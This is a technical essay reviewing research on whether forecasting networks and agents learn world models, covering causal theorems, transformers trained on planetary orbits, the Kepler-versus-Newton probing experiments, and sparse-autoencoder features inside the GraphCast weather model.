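Richens and Everitt's theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because good decisions under interventions already contain information about interventions. Their theorem also doesn't imply that any particular training will produce a robust agent. Suppose a disease causes a symptom and a network learns to diagnose the disease from a record of both. Richens and Everitt point out that to be robust to changes in either variable, the network would need training data that identify the direction of causation, which the record can't do without further assumptions. They call this a hidden causal discovery problem.

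### Agents that can pursue many goals

A researcher can change the agent's goals instead of its world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other. The transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state, never changes. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, is the largest fraction, across all goals, by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible chance.

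To recover the transition function, the researcher sets either-or goals. Suppose that pushing a closed door opens it with probability 0.3. The robot can press a left button and then push 20 times, aiming to open the door *at most* k times, or press a right button and push 20 times, aiming to open it *more than* k times. It closes the door again after each success. When k is 5, the "at most" goal has a 42 percent chance of success, so a competent robot presses right. When k is 6, the chance is 61 percent, so it presses left. The switch at 6 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.3. Any robot that doesn't randomise and has a failure rate below 28 percent has to switch at this point.

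Richens and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated transition probability is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] ),

where p is the true probability. With p at 0.3 and a failure rate of 10 percent, the bound is 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for depth 10,001. At depth 101, raising the failure rate to 50 percent increases the bound only to 0.09, so even an agent that often fails must know a lot about its world if it can pursue very long goals. Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 10 percent is almost five times p itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event's probability.

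The paper tests the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The average error in the recovered transition function still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. Good average performance was therefore enough for the method to work in this small environment.

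An agent that pursues goals only for the next step, which Richens and colleagues call myopic, need not have such a model. It only has to choose the action more likely to work, and that choice is the same whether the two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.3 and 0.2. They prove that an optimal myopic agent's choices can't be used to derive any informative bound on the transition probabilities. This result doesn't count against one-step forecasting models, because a forecaster has to predict the next state, not just choose an action.

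The recovered transition function can still leave causal questions open. Suppose that at every step two lights either both come on or both stay off, with equal probability. Light 1 may switch at random and light 2 copy it within the step, or light 2 may switch at random and light 1 copy it. The transition function is the same in both cases, and an agent can achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing which light copies the other. But if someone jams light 1 on, light 2 will always come on if it copies light 1, and only half the time if light 1 copies it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

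An agent with a single goal needs even less knowledge. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer learns about an unknown world from a policy that is optimal for one reward function. If all transition functions are equally likely beforehand, the observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, although the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities. Performing one task well is therefore weak evidence of a detailed world model.

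### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that make random choices. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that it is enough to use simpler goals, in which the agent chooses between only two sequences, such as several successful pushes in a row or several failed ones. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

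The extension to hidden states is weaker than it looks. It holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart, as long as the goals refer to the true states. There is no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made the required attempts. It only has to get the initial choice between the two options right, which requires knowing transition probabilities between states it can't distinguish. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, the agent may not need those probabilities. Forecasting models fall into this second case, because their loss compares forecasts with observations.

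*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has a result closer to forecasting. The agent bets on whether some event will appear in its future observations after a given sequence of actions. The result requires low regret only on average and allows random choices. Suppose a camera shows a pendulum at its lowest point, and the bob will next appear on the left with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. If both histories are equally common, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them wins half its bets, while the best agent wins 80 percent. The first agent's success rate is therefore 37.5 percent below the best achievable, so an agent with low regret must remember which history occurred.

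Nayebi's result resembles Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof that a perfect predictor must distinguish between pasts with different futures, but it also covers actions and quantifies how much imperfect memory hurts performance. Bets at even odds only test whether a probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with different chances of winning. The agent does not need to encode distinctions that don't affect any bet.

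The recovered probabilities describe interventions only if an agent's choice of action has the same effect as setting the action from outside, which Nayebi states as a separate assumption. They also don't determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. For example, a fair coin toss may determine the next state under either of two actions, and the second action may either keep the result of the toss or reverse it. Each action's probabilities are the same either way, but on an occasion when the agent took the first action, the second would have led to a different state only if it reverses the toss.

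### Why an ordinary forecaster falls outside the theorems

A weather model's forecasts don't change the weather, so Richens and Everitt's framework covers it, but evidence of low regret under interventions is missing. In Model A, the best forecaster's regret is 0 on the undisturbed record but 9 when an experimenter sets X to 3, because it forecasts 3 for Y and a forecaster who knew the causal structure would forecast 0.

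A weather model meets the theorem's premises only if its forecasts stay close to the best possible ones after someone alters the sea temperature, the humidity or any other cause of the quantities it predicts. The model must also be able to receive or infer the change. Anyone who cites the theorem to argue that an accurate weather model has learned the causes is assuming this robustness, which they would need to demonstrate.

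### Training data that include changes

A developer can bring a forecaster closer to the premises by training it on data from many settings. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn a causal model, since an agent can't generalise to all the interventions without one. But the incentive depends on what varies between the environments. Data from populations of predators and prey that differ only in their hunting rate can favour the rival formula, so training on many settings isn't enough if some of the relevant causes never change.

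A forecaster can also take actions as inputs. Such a model is trained directly on the transition function that Richens and colleagues have to extract from an agent's choices. If the logged actions meet Kori and Russo's conditions, the model correctly forecasts the effects of those actions, at least where it has enough data. A robot that moves its arm at random can collect suitable logs, but they will contain no information about how the arm would behave with a different motor unless somebody sometimes changes the motor.

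*stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports that most action-driven models succeeded far less often when they had to plan in slightly altered scenes. Adding a few distracting objects did little harm, but performance fell quickly as the number grew. In Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the model's prediction errors were about the same for successful and failed plans. A low average prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a model will support good decisions, even when its training data include actions.

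Deliberate interventions in the training data seem to help more. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) finds that they helped models generalise to larger numbers of agents. When models trained on the same data and observed everything, those with the correct causal graph built in were as accurate outside the training distribution as those without it, which suggests that the data mattered more than the graph. The graph did help when part of the state was hidden or the layout of the environment changed. The paper calls learning robust causal representations "practically intractable" when the data consists of correlated, low-level sensor readings with few interventions.

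That limit matters for models that learn from satellite images or other raw measurements. An agent might make good use of a few interventions by choosing them itself. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) describes an agent that picks its interventions to discover causal links, including links that appear or disappear as a hidden condition changes. The agent generalised to unfamiliar contexts in artificial tasks and in a robot-arm task. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) instead adds a module that arranges the model's internal variables in a causal graph, which improved generalisation and the consistency of the model's answers about alternative actions. Both methods build causal structure into the model, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary forecaster would learn the same structure from the same data.

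Nobody can run the necessary experiments on the atmosphere at full scale. Developers could train a forecasting model on simulations that vary the sunlight or the sea temperature, but the model would then learn the simulator's response to these changes, including its errors.

### Containing a causal model and being able to use it

Even an agent that meets every premise may not store a causal model in a form it can use. The agent in the sprinkler example could be just a long table listing the best guess for every intervention and every value of q. The probability 0.7 can be calculated from the table, because its entries switch from "wet" to "dry" at q = 5/7, but no entry holds that number. If the penalty for wrongly guessing "dry" doubled, some entries would no longer be the best guesses. A researcher who had extracted the 0.7 could calculate the new ones.

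The Alignment Forum post objects to the title of Richens and Everitt's paper, arguing that "world model" ought to mean a part of the agent that the agent consults, whereas the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's behaviour. The theorem is worded more carefully than the title, describing the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Richens and colleagues likewise state that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. Because a real network has limited size, the model plausibly takes a more compact form than a table, but none of these theorems establishes which form.

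Researchers can also underestimate what a network has learned if they judge it only by its choices, because it may encode an accurate model but plan badly. Richens and colleagues note that a probe might succeed in such a case even though their own method fails. Researchers therefore need to examine a network's activations as well as its behaviour.

Richens and Everitt point to a 2022 experiment in which researchers did both. A transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello encoded the positions of the pieces. When the researchers edited this encoding, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even for boards that could not have occurred in training. So a passive forecaster can learn a representation of the state and use it to make predictions. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the past moves determine the whole board and the rules are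 the same in every game. The edits changed only the board, so they don't show what the network would predict if the rules changed.

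## Planetary orbits as a controlled test

Planetary orbits are a harder test than Othello, because only one of the two good ways to predict them uses the mechanism. A forecaster can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler did. Or it can use Newton's laws to calculate the sun's pull on the planet at each moment and how that pull bends its path. The two methods give the same orbit as long as nothing disturbs the planet. Researchers can simulate any number of orbits with a known force at every point, so they can check which method a network's behaviour resembles.

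Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each system had one to ten planets, and the data gave the positions of the planets and the sun every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The transformer learned to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

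The network predicts orbits in new solar systems accurately. Its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, but a high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between records. Repeating the last position accounts for about 99.8 percent of the variation around an orbit's mean. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times lower than that of this simple rule one step ahead, and about 1,000 times lower 100 steps ahead.

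### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed a test called the inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read a quantity from the network's activations. It examines how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. A few examples always allow many generalisations, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some of them. A network that has organised what it learned around the true state should prefer generalisations that depend on the state. The test goes as follows:

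1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned. For a planet and its sun, this consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity.
2. Make up many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. The orbit test used 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and every answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each task, which means training it a little further, and record its answers for new inputs.
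4. Compare the answers across all the tasks. Inputs with similar states should get similar answers, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

The test compares the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that learns the same tasks but receives the true state as its input. The transformer did poorly by comparison, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

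Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. For the planets of the real solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points and had the network predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, whereas an oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

A larger test used 10,000 simulated systems and considered only the strength of the force. The correct formula is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of the network's predictions, which they call galaxies, and obtained five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five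 didn't include the distance. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to the oracle's predictions.

The experiment is good evidence that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but it doesn't support Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same fine-tuned network's predictions on the same test set. If those predictions follow no simple formula, the search will fit the chance features of each draw and return a new formula every time.

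### Board positions and legal moves

The same paper applies the probe to two systems with a finite number of states. In the "lattice" task, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. The other task is Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network, and nearly all the networks' top predictions were legal moves. They then gave each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on a few labelled examples, and measured whether sequences that lead to the same state got the same answer and whether sequences that lead to different states got different answers. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

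The networks did well on very short lines, worse on longer ones, and poorly on Othello. The transformer's Othello scores were 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer fine-tuned on the same examples scored 0.71 and 0.84.

Training on Othello did teach the transformer something about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more pieces, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the untrained network. It also did better on two other questions about the board. Training had made some functions of the board much easier to learn, but not the arbitrary labels that the probe uses.

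The networks were more likely to treat two different boards as the same when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. In a separate test, a network that had to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. We would expect this from a loss that scores only the next move, because a transformer has access to the full list of moves at every turn and doesn't need to distinguish two boards until the difference affects which moves are legal.

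These results are compatible with the earlier Othello experiment, in which editing the network's encoded board changed the moves it predicted, because the inductive bias probe tests how a network behaves after further training on a different task.

### Does an orbit reveal a force?

A planet's acceleration is the force on it divided by its own mass m. With M for the mass of the sun, this is

a = F/m = (GMm/r²)/m = GM/r².

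The planet's mass m cancels out of its equation of motion, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit. The size and period of the orbit determine GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, and therefore the acceleration at every point. The force also depends on m, which has to be determined from other data.

The input to Vafa and colleagues' network contained no masses. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, and the researchers describe the sun's movement as negligible. A planet as heavy as Jupiter, at Jupiter's distance, would shift the sun by about 0.005 AU, less than the 0.014 AU width of one bin. The planets' masses ranged from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the mass of our sun. Two planets with the same record could therefore be subject to forces that differ by a factor of 10,000, so the record identifies a planet's acceleration but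 not the force on it.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues found the same limit in real data. They trained a network to infer the masses of the sun, planets and large moons from their movements. Its estimates were worst for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moon. The researchers call such masses "unidentifiable".

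This matters more for some tests than others, and it is a serious problem for the five force laws. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for it by adding two labelled points from every test orbit to the fine-tuning data. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, one label is enough to determine Gm₁m₂ for that orbit. But the network had to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits and recognise each orbit later, while the oracle received both masses as inputs. A network that had learned Newton's laws perfectly could have failed this test, so it would have been fairer to have it predict the acceleration instead.

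The missing masses don't explain why the network predicted forces so poorly for the real solar system. The researchers divided the forces on each planet by the largest one in its sequence, which canceled out the planet's mass. Most of the orbits are nearly circular, so the network had to predict little more than the direction from the planet to the sun. The missing masses don't readily explain the main probe's result either. The planet's mass was one of the six numbers used to create the synthetic tasks, but it was at most 0.001, while positions ran to tens of AU. Unless the researchers rescaled the numbers, the mass hardly affected the answers.

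A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, using positions relative to their common centre of mass. Both bodies move visibly in this data. The sizes of their orbits give the ratio of the masses and the period gives the sum, so both masses can be worked out from the record, although the bins blur the slow movement of widely separated pairs. The network still did badly on the probe, and symbolic regression on its force predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

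The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which much stronger models have since replaced. The prompt gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them, without mentioning that it was a force. Anyone who guessed the inverse-square rule could have used one of the 10 values to calculate the force at all the other times, but most of the models' answers were poor.

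In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) first check how much information the observations contain. In their simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Before examining any forecasting model, they train a separate network on the correct values to estimate each quantity from the raw observations, which indicates how much a forecasting model could have learned. When the finger was mostly in contact with the object, this network recovered drag with an R² of only 0.41, so the 0.12 that a probe recovered from the forecasting model's activations is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. When the object glided freely, the observations determined its drag almost exactly.

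Tan and colleagues then test whether the forecasts depend on each quantity as they should. As drag increased, the model's forecast glides shortened at 1.04 times the true rate, even though a probe recovered much less about drag from the activations than the observations contained. Another version of the model encoded drag almost perfectly but forecast that objects with more drag would glide further. With the same procedure applied to records of a single planet and a fixed sun, the estimate of the planet's mass would be no better than a guess, and the researchers would know to test acceleration instead of force.

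### Seven thousand unrelated bins

*From Kepler to Newton* (Ziming Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network receives positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Nothing in the input indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa's group had released and trained a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding. The R² was about 0.86. If all bins count equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, twice the distance from the sun to Jupiter. Points on a circle ended up as four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant.

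The network's forecasts were accurate to a small fraction of an AU, so it must have handled positions precisely in some form that a linear probe on the embeddings misses. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" on the grounds that a network that can't work out distances can't work out gravity. But the poor map does help explain the failures that missing masses can't. A network that learns the force at a few labelled points has to extend it to neighbouring points, which is difficult if it doesn't represent them as neighbours.

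In smaller experiments with waves in one dimension, the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. According to the fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Increasing the embedding length beyond about 8 made little difference.

The simplest remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that with ordinary coordinates, small errors build up during a rollout until the planet falls into the sun or flies off, whereas bins limit these errors by restricting each prediction to a fixed set of values. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while leaving the target exact, which teaches the network to correct errors in its input. With a well-chosen amount of noise,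 the network with ordinary coordinates beat the best network with bins at every size of training set. Without noise, it could do worse than the network with bins when there was a lot of training data.

### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

Even with a perfect map, the network might predict orbits without computing forces. Liu and colleagues tested this on orbits of one planet around a fixed sun. They set GM to 1 for every orbit, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position, and treated the force as equal to the acceleration, which removes the problem of the missing mass. Each record covers at least one full orbit and has 100 positions at time intervals of 0.2, in units where a planet at distance 1 completes an orbit in 6.28.

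They varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network receives, and trained linear probes to read two kinds of quantity from its activations. The first was the strength of the force and its two components. The second was the parameters of the ellipse: its long and short half-axes and a vector that gives its orientation and elongation. The table gives the approximate R² at the best layer.

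| Quantity | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse parameters | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew between these two lengths, the force became steadily harder to read from the network and the ellipse became easier to read. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network with a short context is Newtonian and the one with a long context is Keplerian.

The result for the short context follows largely from the mathematics. Let r(t) be the planet's position at step t, v its velocity, a its acceleration and Δt the time between steps. For a short step,

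- r(t+1) ≈ r(t) + vΔt + ½aΔt²
- r(t−1) ≈ r(t) − vΔt + ½aΔt²

Adding the two lines removes the velocity, and rearranging gives

r(t+1) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−1) + aΔt².

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. For a planet at distance 1, the bend is 0.04 per step. A network that receives only two positions can get the straight line by simple arithmetic, but to forecast accurately it has to compute the acceleration, or something equivalent to it. Limiting the context to two positions therefore nearly guarantees that the force is present in some form. (The formula breaks down where a planet on a small, elongated orbit sweeps past the sun, because it covers too much of the orbit in one step.)

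The same formula weakens the evidence from the probes. If the activations contain the last two positions and the forecast, a linear probe can recover both components of the acceleration by subtraction, however the network produced the forecast. Two positions also determine the ellipse when GM is known, so a network with a context of 2 could in principle compute the ellipse and use it to forecast the next position. Recovering the strength of the force is better evidence, since no linear combination of positions gives it. But the strength depends only on the current position, so a network might encode it in a form the probe can read without using it to make the forecast.

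### What prediction pressure favoured

In this experiment, the networks with longer contexts forecast better, so a developer who chose the context length by forecast error would have selected the geometric solution, in which the network fits ellipses. The network became "Newtonian" only after the researchers removed the information that made the better forecasts possible.

Liu and colleagues attribute the long context's advantage to noise. If each past position has an independent error, the error in 2r(t) − r(t−1) is 2.2 times as large as the error in a single position. The training noise that gave the best forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, more than twice the 0.04 by which gravity bends the path of a planet at distance 1. A network with 100 positions can average out much of this noise by fitting a curve to them, which is impossible with only two. The long context's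 advantage may therefore be smaller when positions are exact.

The bins in the original experiment have a similar effect. In one week, the sun's gravity bends the Earth's path by 0.0145 AU, about the width of one bin. At Jupiter's distance, the bend is 27 times smaller. Two or three binned positions a week apart contain almost no information about an outer planet's acceleration, so the network has to use a much longer stretch of the orbit.

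*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another type of predictive network that recovered a regularity of orbits, after training on simulated positions and velocities. The frequencies of its internal components scaled as orbit size to the power −1.4991, which closely matches the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. But that law relates the sizes of orbits to their periods and, like Kepler's other laws, does not include force.

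Ziming Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), argues that the ellipse is as valid a model as the force when the only task is to predict undisturbed orbits. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where Newton's laws still hold but ellipses don't fit. He also proposes networks in which only some components are restricted to the recent past, because a strict limit on context would harm tasks that need a long memory. The suggestion about variety is consistent with the results on invariance if the added systems differ in ways an ellipse can't fit.

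### A kick in mid-orbit

Liu and colleagues used only probes and didn't edit the encoded force. If the network with the short context forecasts by computing the force, raising the encoded horizontal force by 0.5 should move the next position by 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02. In the network with the long context, changing the encoded semi-major axis should put the planet on a larger or smaller ellipse.

Such edits can give a different result from a probe. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained small networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a planet and another body attracted to a fixed centre. Linear probes recovered the planet's energy with an R² of 0.80 and the other body's angular momentum with an R² of 0.99. But when the researchers replaced the encoded value with the value from a different state, the change in the forecast had almost no correlation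 with the change in the encoded quantity. An edit to the force might still work, because predicting the next state from position and velocity requires the acceleration but not the energy. Liao and Cao also caution that a network may encode a quantity in several places, so editing one of them may not change the copy that the network uses.

An earlier study of a simpler system, *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024), goes beyond reading quantities from activations. It sets out criteria for showing that a network uses an intermediate quantity, and applies them to transformers that predict the motion of a damped spring. It concludes that the transformers use a known numerical method.

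A kick to the planet would test the forecasts directly. Suppose a planet is moving in a circle at distance 1 when a kick raises its speed by 10 percent without changing its direction. This state-setting intervention puts the planet on an ellipse that reaches a distance of 1.53, well within the range of the training orbits. No network can predict the kick, but one step later a network with a context of 2 has two positions on the new orbit, so its forecasts should be right again. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions still has 99 from the old circle. Its forecasts should be wrong until enough of those have dropped out of the context, unless it has learned to ignore them.

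The kick would distinguish forecasts based on the recent past from forecasts based on the whole orbit. It would not show that the short-context network computes a force, because any accurate forecaster that receives only two positions will pass. Researchers would also need to change the law. If the sun suddenly lost 20 percent of its mass, the planet would move onto a different ellipse, with a semi-major axis of 1.33. The networks in this study couldn't predict that, since GM was 1 in every training orbit and two positions don't reveal it. A network trained on suns of different masses, with at least three positions as input, could calculate the new acceleration from the curve of the path. It would pass if it then correctly forecast the new orbit at distances that its input from after the mass loss did not cover.

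Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, ran a test of this kind on video models. They adapted six existing models to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The models received the ceiling's movement as an input, and the training objective included no physical law. Six seconds into a clip, the researchers halved the shaking, replaced it with a different pattern or stopped it. They then compared the predicted change in the lamp's movement with the change given by the equation of motion. Five models followed at least 53 of the 63 edits closely, while the sixth followed 27.

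The same study found a failure that didn't show up in average accuracy. When the researchers released the lamp from rest at 60 degrees, five models predicted the swing correctly if they were first given two seconds of earlier movement. Given a single image, only one of them did so with any consistency, and another predicted that the lamp would hang motionless in the air. These networks had learned how the lamp moves but often couldn't infer its state from one image.

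The lamp experiment is more favourable to a forecasting model than the orbits are. Its training data contained many different earthquakes, none of which depended on the lamp, so the models in effect learned from thousands of interventions on the ceiling. The orbit records contained no disturbances.

### Networks with Newton's laws built in

Other networks have recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, with more help from their designers. Lemos and colleagues used 30 years of data on 31 bodies in the real solar system. Their graph network represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, a small neural network computes a vector from the displacement between the two bodies and a trainable number for each. The design builds in Newton's third law by making the vectors on the two bodies equal and opposite. It builds in his second law by dividing the sum of the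 vectors on each body by that body's number to get its acceleration. The vectors therefore act as forces and the trainable numbers as masses, and the network only has to learn how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

Symbolic regression on the arrows then produced the correct formula, Gm₁m₂/r². The masses the network learned were off by 9.1 percent on average. After the researchers replaced the neural part with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network, whose forecasts began to drift after several months.

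The network that succeeded and the transformer that failed differed in their data as well as their architecture. Lemos and colleagues used data from the real solar system, where moons and planets pull on one another, so the data contain information about many of the masses. They also trained their network on accelerations, while the transformer had to learn from binned positions. They knew where to look for the force because they had designed part of the network to represent it, and they state that the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions. An ordinary transformer has no set of activations designated as the force, so a researcher has to start by looking for it with a probe.

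## Physical variables inside weather and fluid models

Researchers looking for physical variables inside weather and fluid models have far more activations to search. At every layer, the large version of GraphCast holds 512 unlabeled numbers for each of 40,962 points around the globe, about 21 million in all. Researchers have still found patterns in such activations that follow hurricanes and sea ice, and others that create a vortex when added to the network. How much each finding shows depends on the method used.

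### What each method can support

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state three things before making a claim about a network's internals: the quantity they want to know, the edits they allow themselves, and the rival explanations their evidence can't exclude. "GraphCast represents cyclones", for example, is too vague to test. It could mean that a probe can detect cyclones from the activations, that editing the activations changes the forecast, or that the forecast for one particular storm would have been weaker without certain activations. The last claim is the hardest to support because the answer depends on what else in the network stays fixed when those activations are removed.

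| Method | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Someone can read the quantity from the activations | Whether the network uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few features at a time are enough to rebuild the activations | Whether other features would do as well, and whether a feature means what its label suggests |
| Activation edit | Changing these activations changes the forecast in the cases tested | Whether the forecast needs them, and whether the edit changes only one quantity |

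Results from sparse autoencoders need the most caution, because many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. One may contain a single feature for tropical cyclones, while another has separate features for Atlantic hurricanes and Pacific typhoons. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the features are the variables the network uses. Joshi and colleagues also point to evidence that automatic descriptions of features can score well even when the structure behind them is random.

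The activations that an edit changes may not be necessary for the forecast, since other parts of the network may be able to perform the same function. To test this, researchers have to remove the activations as well as add to them. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on network internals and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.

### The features in GraphCast

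In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast. They ran the large model for one forecast step from each six-hourly snapshot in 40 years of weather data and collected the activations at layer 8 of 16. If v is the list of 512 activations at one point on the globe, their main autoencoder approximates it as

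v ≈ b + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆.

Each w is a feature, a fixed list of 512 numbers, and its α measures how active the feature is at that point. The list b is constant. Training adjusts the features to make the approximation close, with at most 32 of the 4,096 αs nonzero at any point. The autoencoder receives no labels, so the researchers have to interpret each feature by mapping where and when it is active and looking for something they know that matches.

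Two features rise and fall over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. Sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers this missing part of the state, though they note that they have shown only a correlation. The correlation also has simpler explanations. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, and GraphCast receives incoming sunlight and near-surface air temperature as inputs. A feature for cold air in the dark polar months would therefore follow the ice closely without containing any further information about it. A better test would compare the same date in years with unusually large and unusually small ice cover. If the feature followed the ice more closely than temperature does in those comparisons, the case for an encoded sea-ice variable would be much stronger.

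Many other features follow the time of day or the season. To find out how much of this came from training, MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the procedure on a GraphCast with random parameters. Its features also had daily and seasonal peaks, so these peaks are not evidence of learning. Even an untrained network preserves the cycles in its input, in scrambled form. Among the 20 most active features, those from the trained network looked more like weather patterns, while those from the untrained network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe. The researchers made this comparison by eye, and they report no cyclone or sea-ice results for the untrained network. They also found features in the trained network that follow the layout of GraphCast's internal grid and often have nothing to do with the weather.

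The best-supported feature is number 3243, which is active in tropical cyclones. Using weather maps on which people had marked cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette trained a separate probe on each feature to predict whether a point lay inside one. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of cyclone points that a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, the same as a probe would score if both shares were 48 percent. This is a good result for a single feature, since only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone. The feature was active in every major ocean basin where cyclones occur and followed individual storms along their paths.

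The best single neuron (one of the 512 activations) had an F1 score of only 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette describe as essentially random. But cyclones are so rare that a neuron could detect 90 percent of the cyclone points, raise a false alarm at just 1.8 percent of the others, and still score 0.01, because its false alarms would outnumber its correct detections by 200 to 1. The probes' training made false alarms more likely by giving the few cyclone points as much total weight as all the others. A sparse feature is exactly zero at most points, which helps it avoid false alarms. The comparison therefore shows that feature 3243 is a much cleaner detector than any one neuron, but measuring how well GraphCast encodes cyclones would require a probe that uses all 512 activations together.

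Results for other kinds of weather were more mixed. For atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, the best single neuron scored 0.30, close to the scores of the autoencoders' features. For blocking, in which a stationary high-pressure area diverts the weather for days, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may still encode blocking, because each probe used one feature at one point and could miss a pattern that covers a large region.

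The features also depend on the autoencoder. Dictionaries of 2,048 or 4,096 features gave the best cyclone detectors, and MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger dictionaries split cyclones into several regional types. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) gives a clearer example from SONNY, a smaller weather model. Cheon trained two autoencoders on the same activations, one with the standard rule for switching features on and the other with a learned response curve for each feature. They accounted for similar shares of the variation, 87 and 84 percent.

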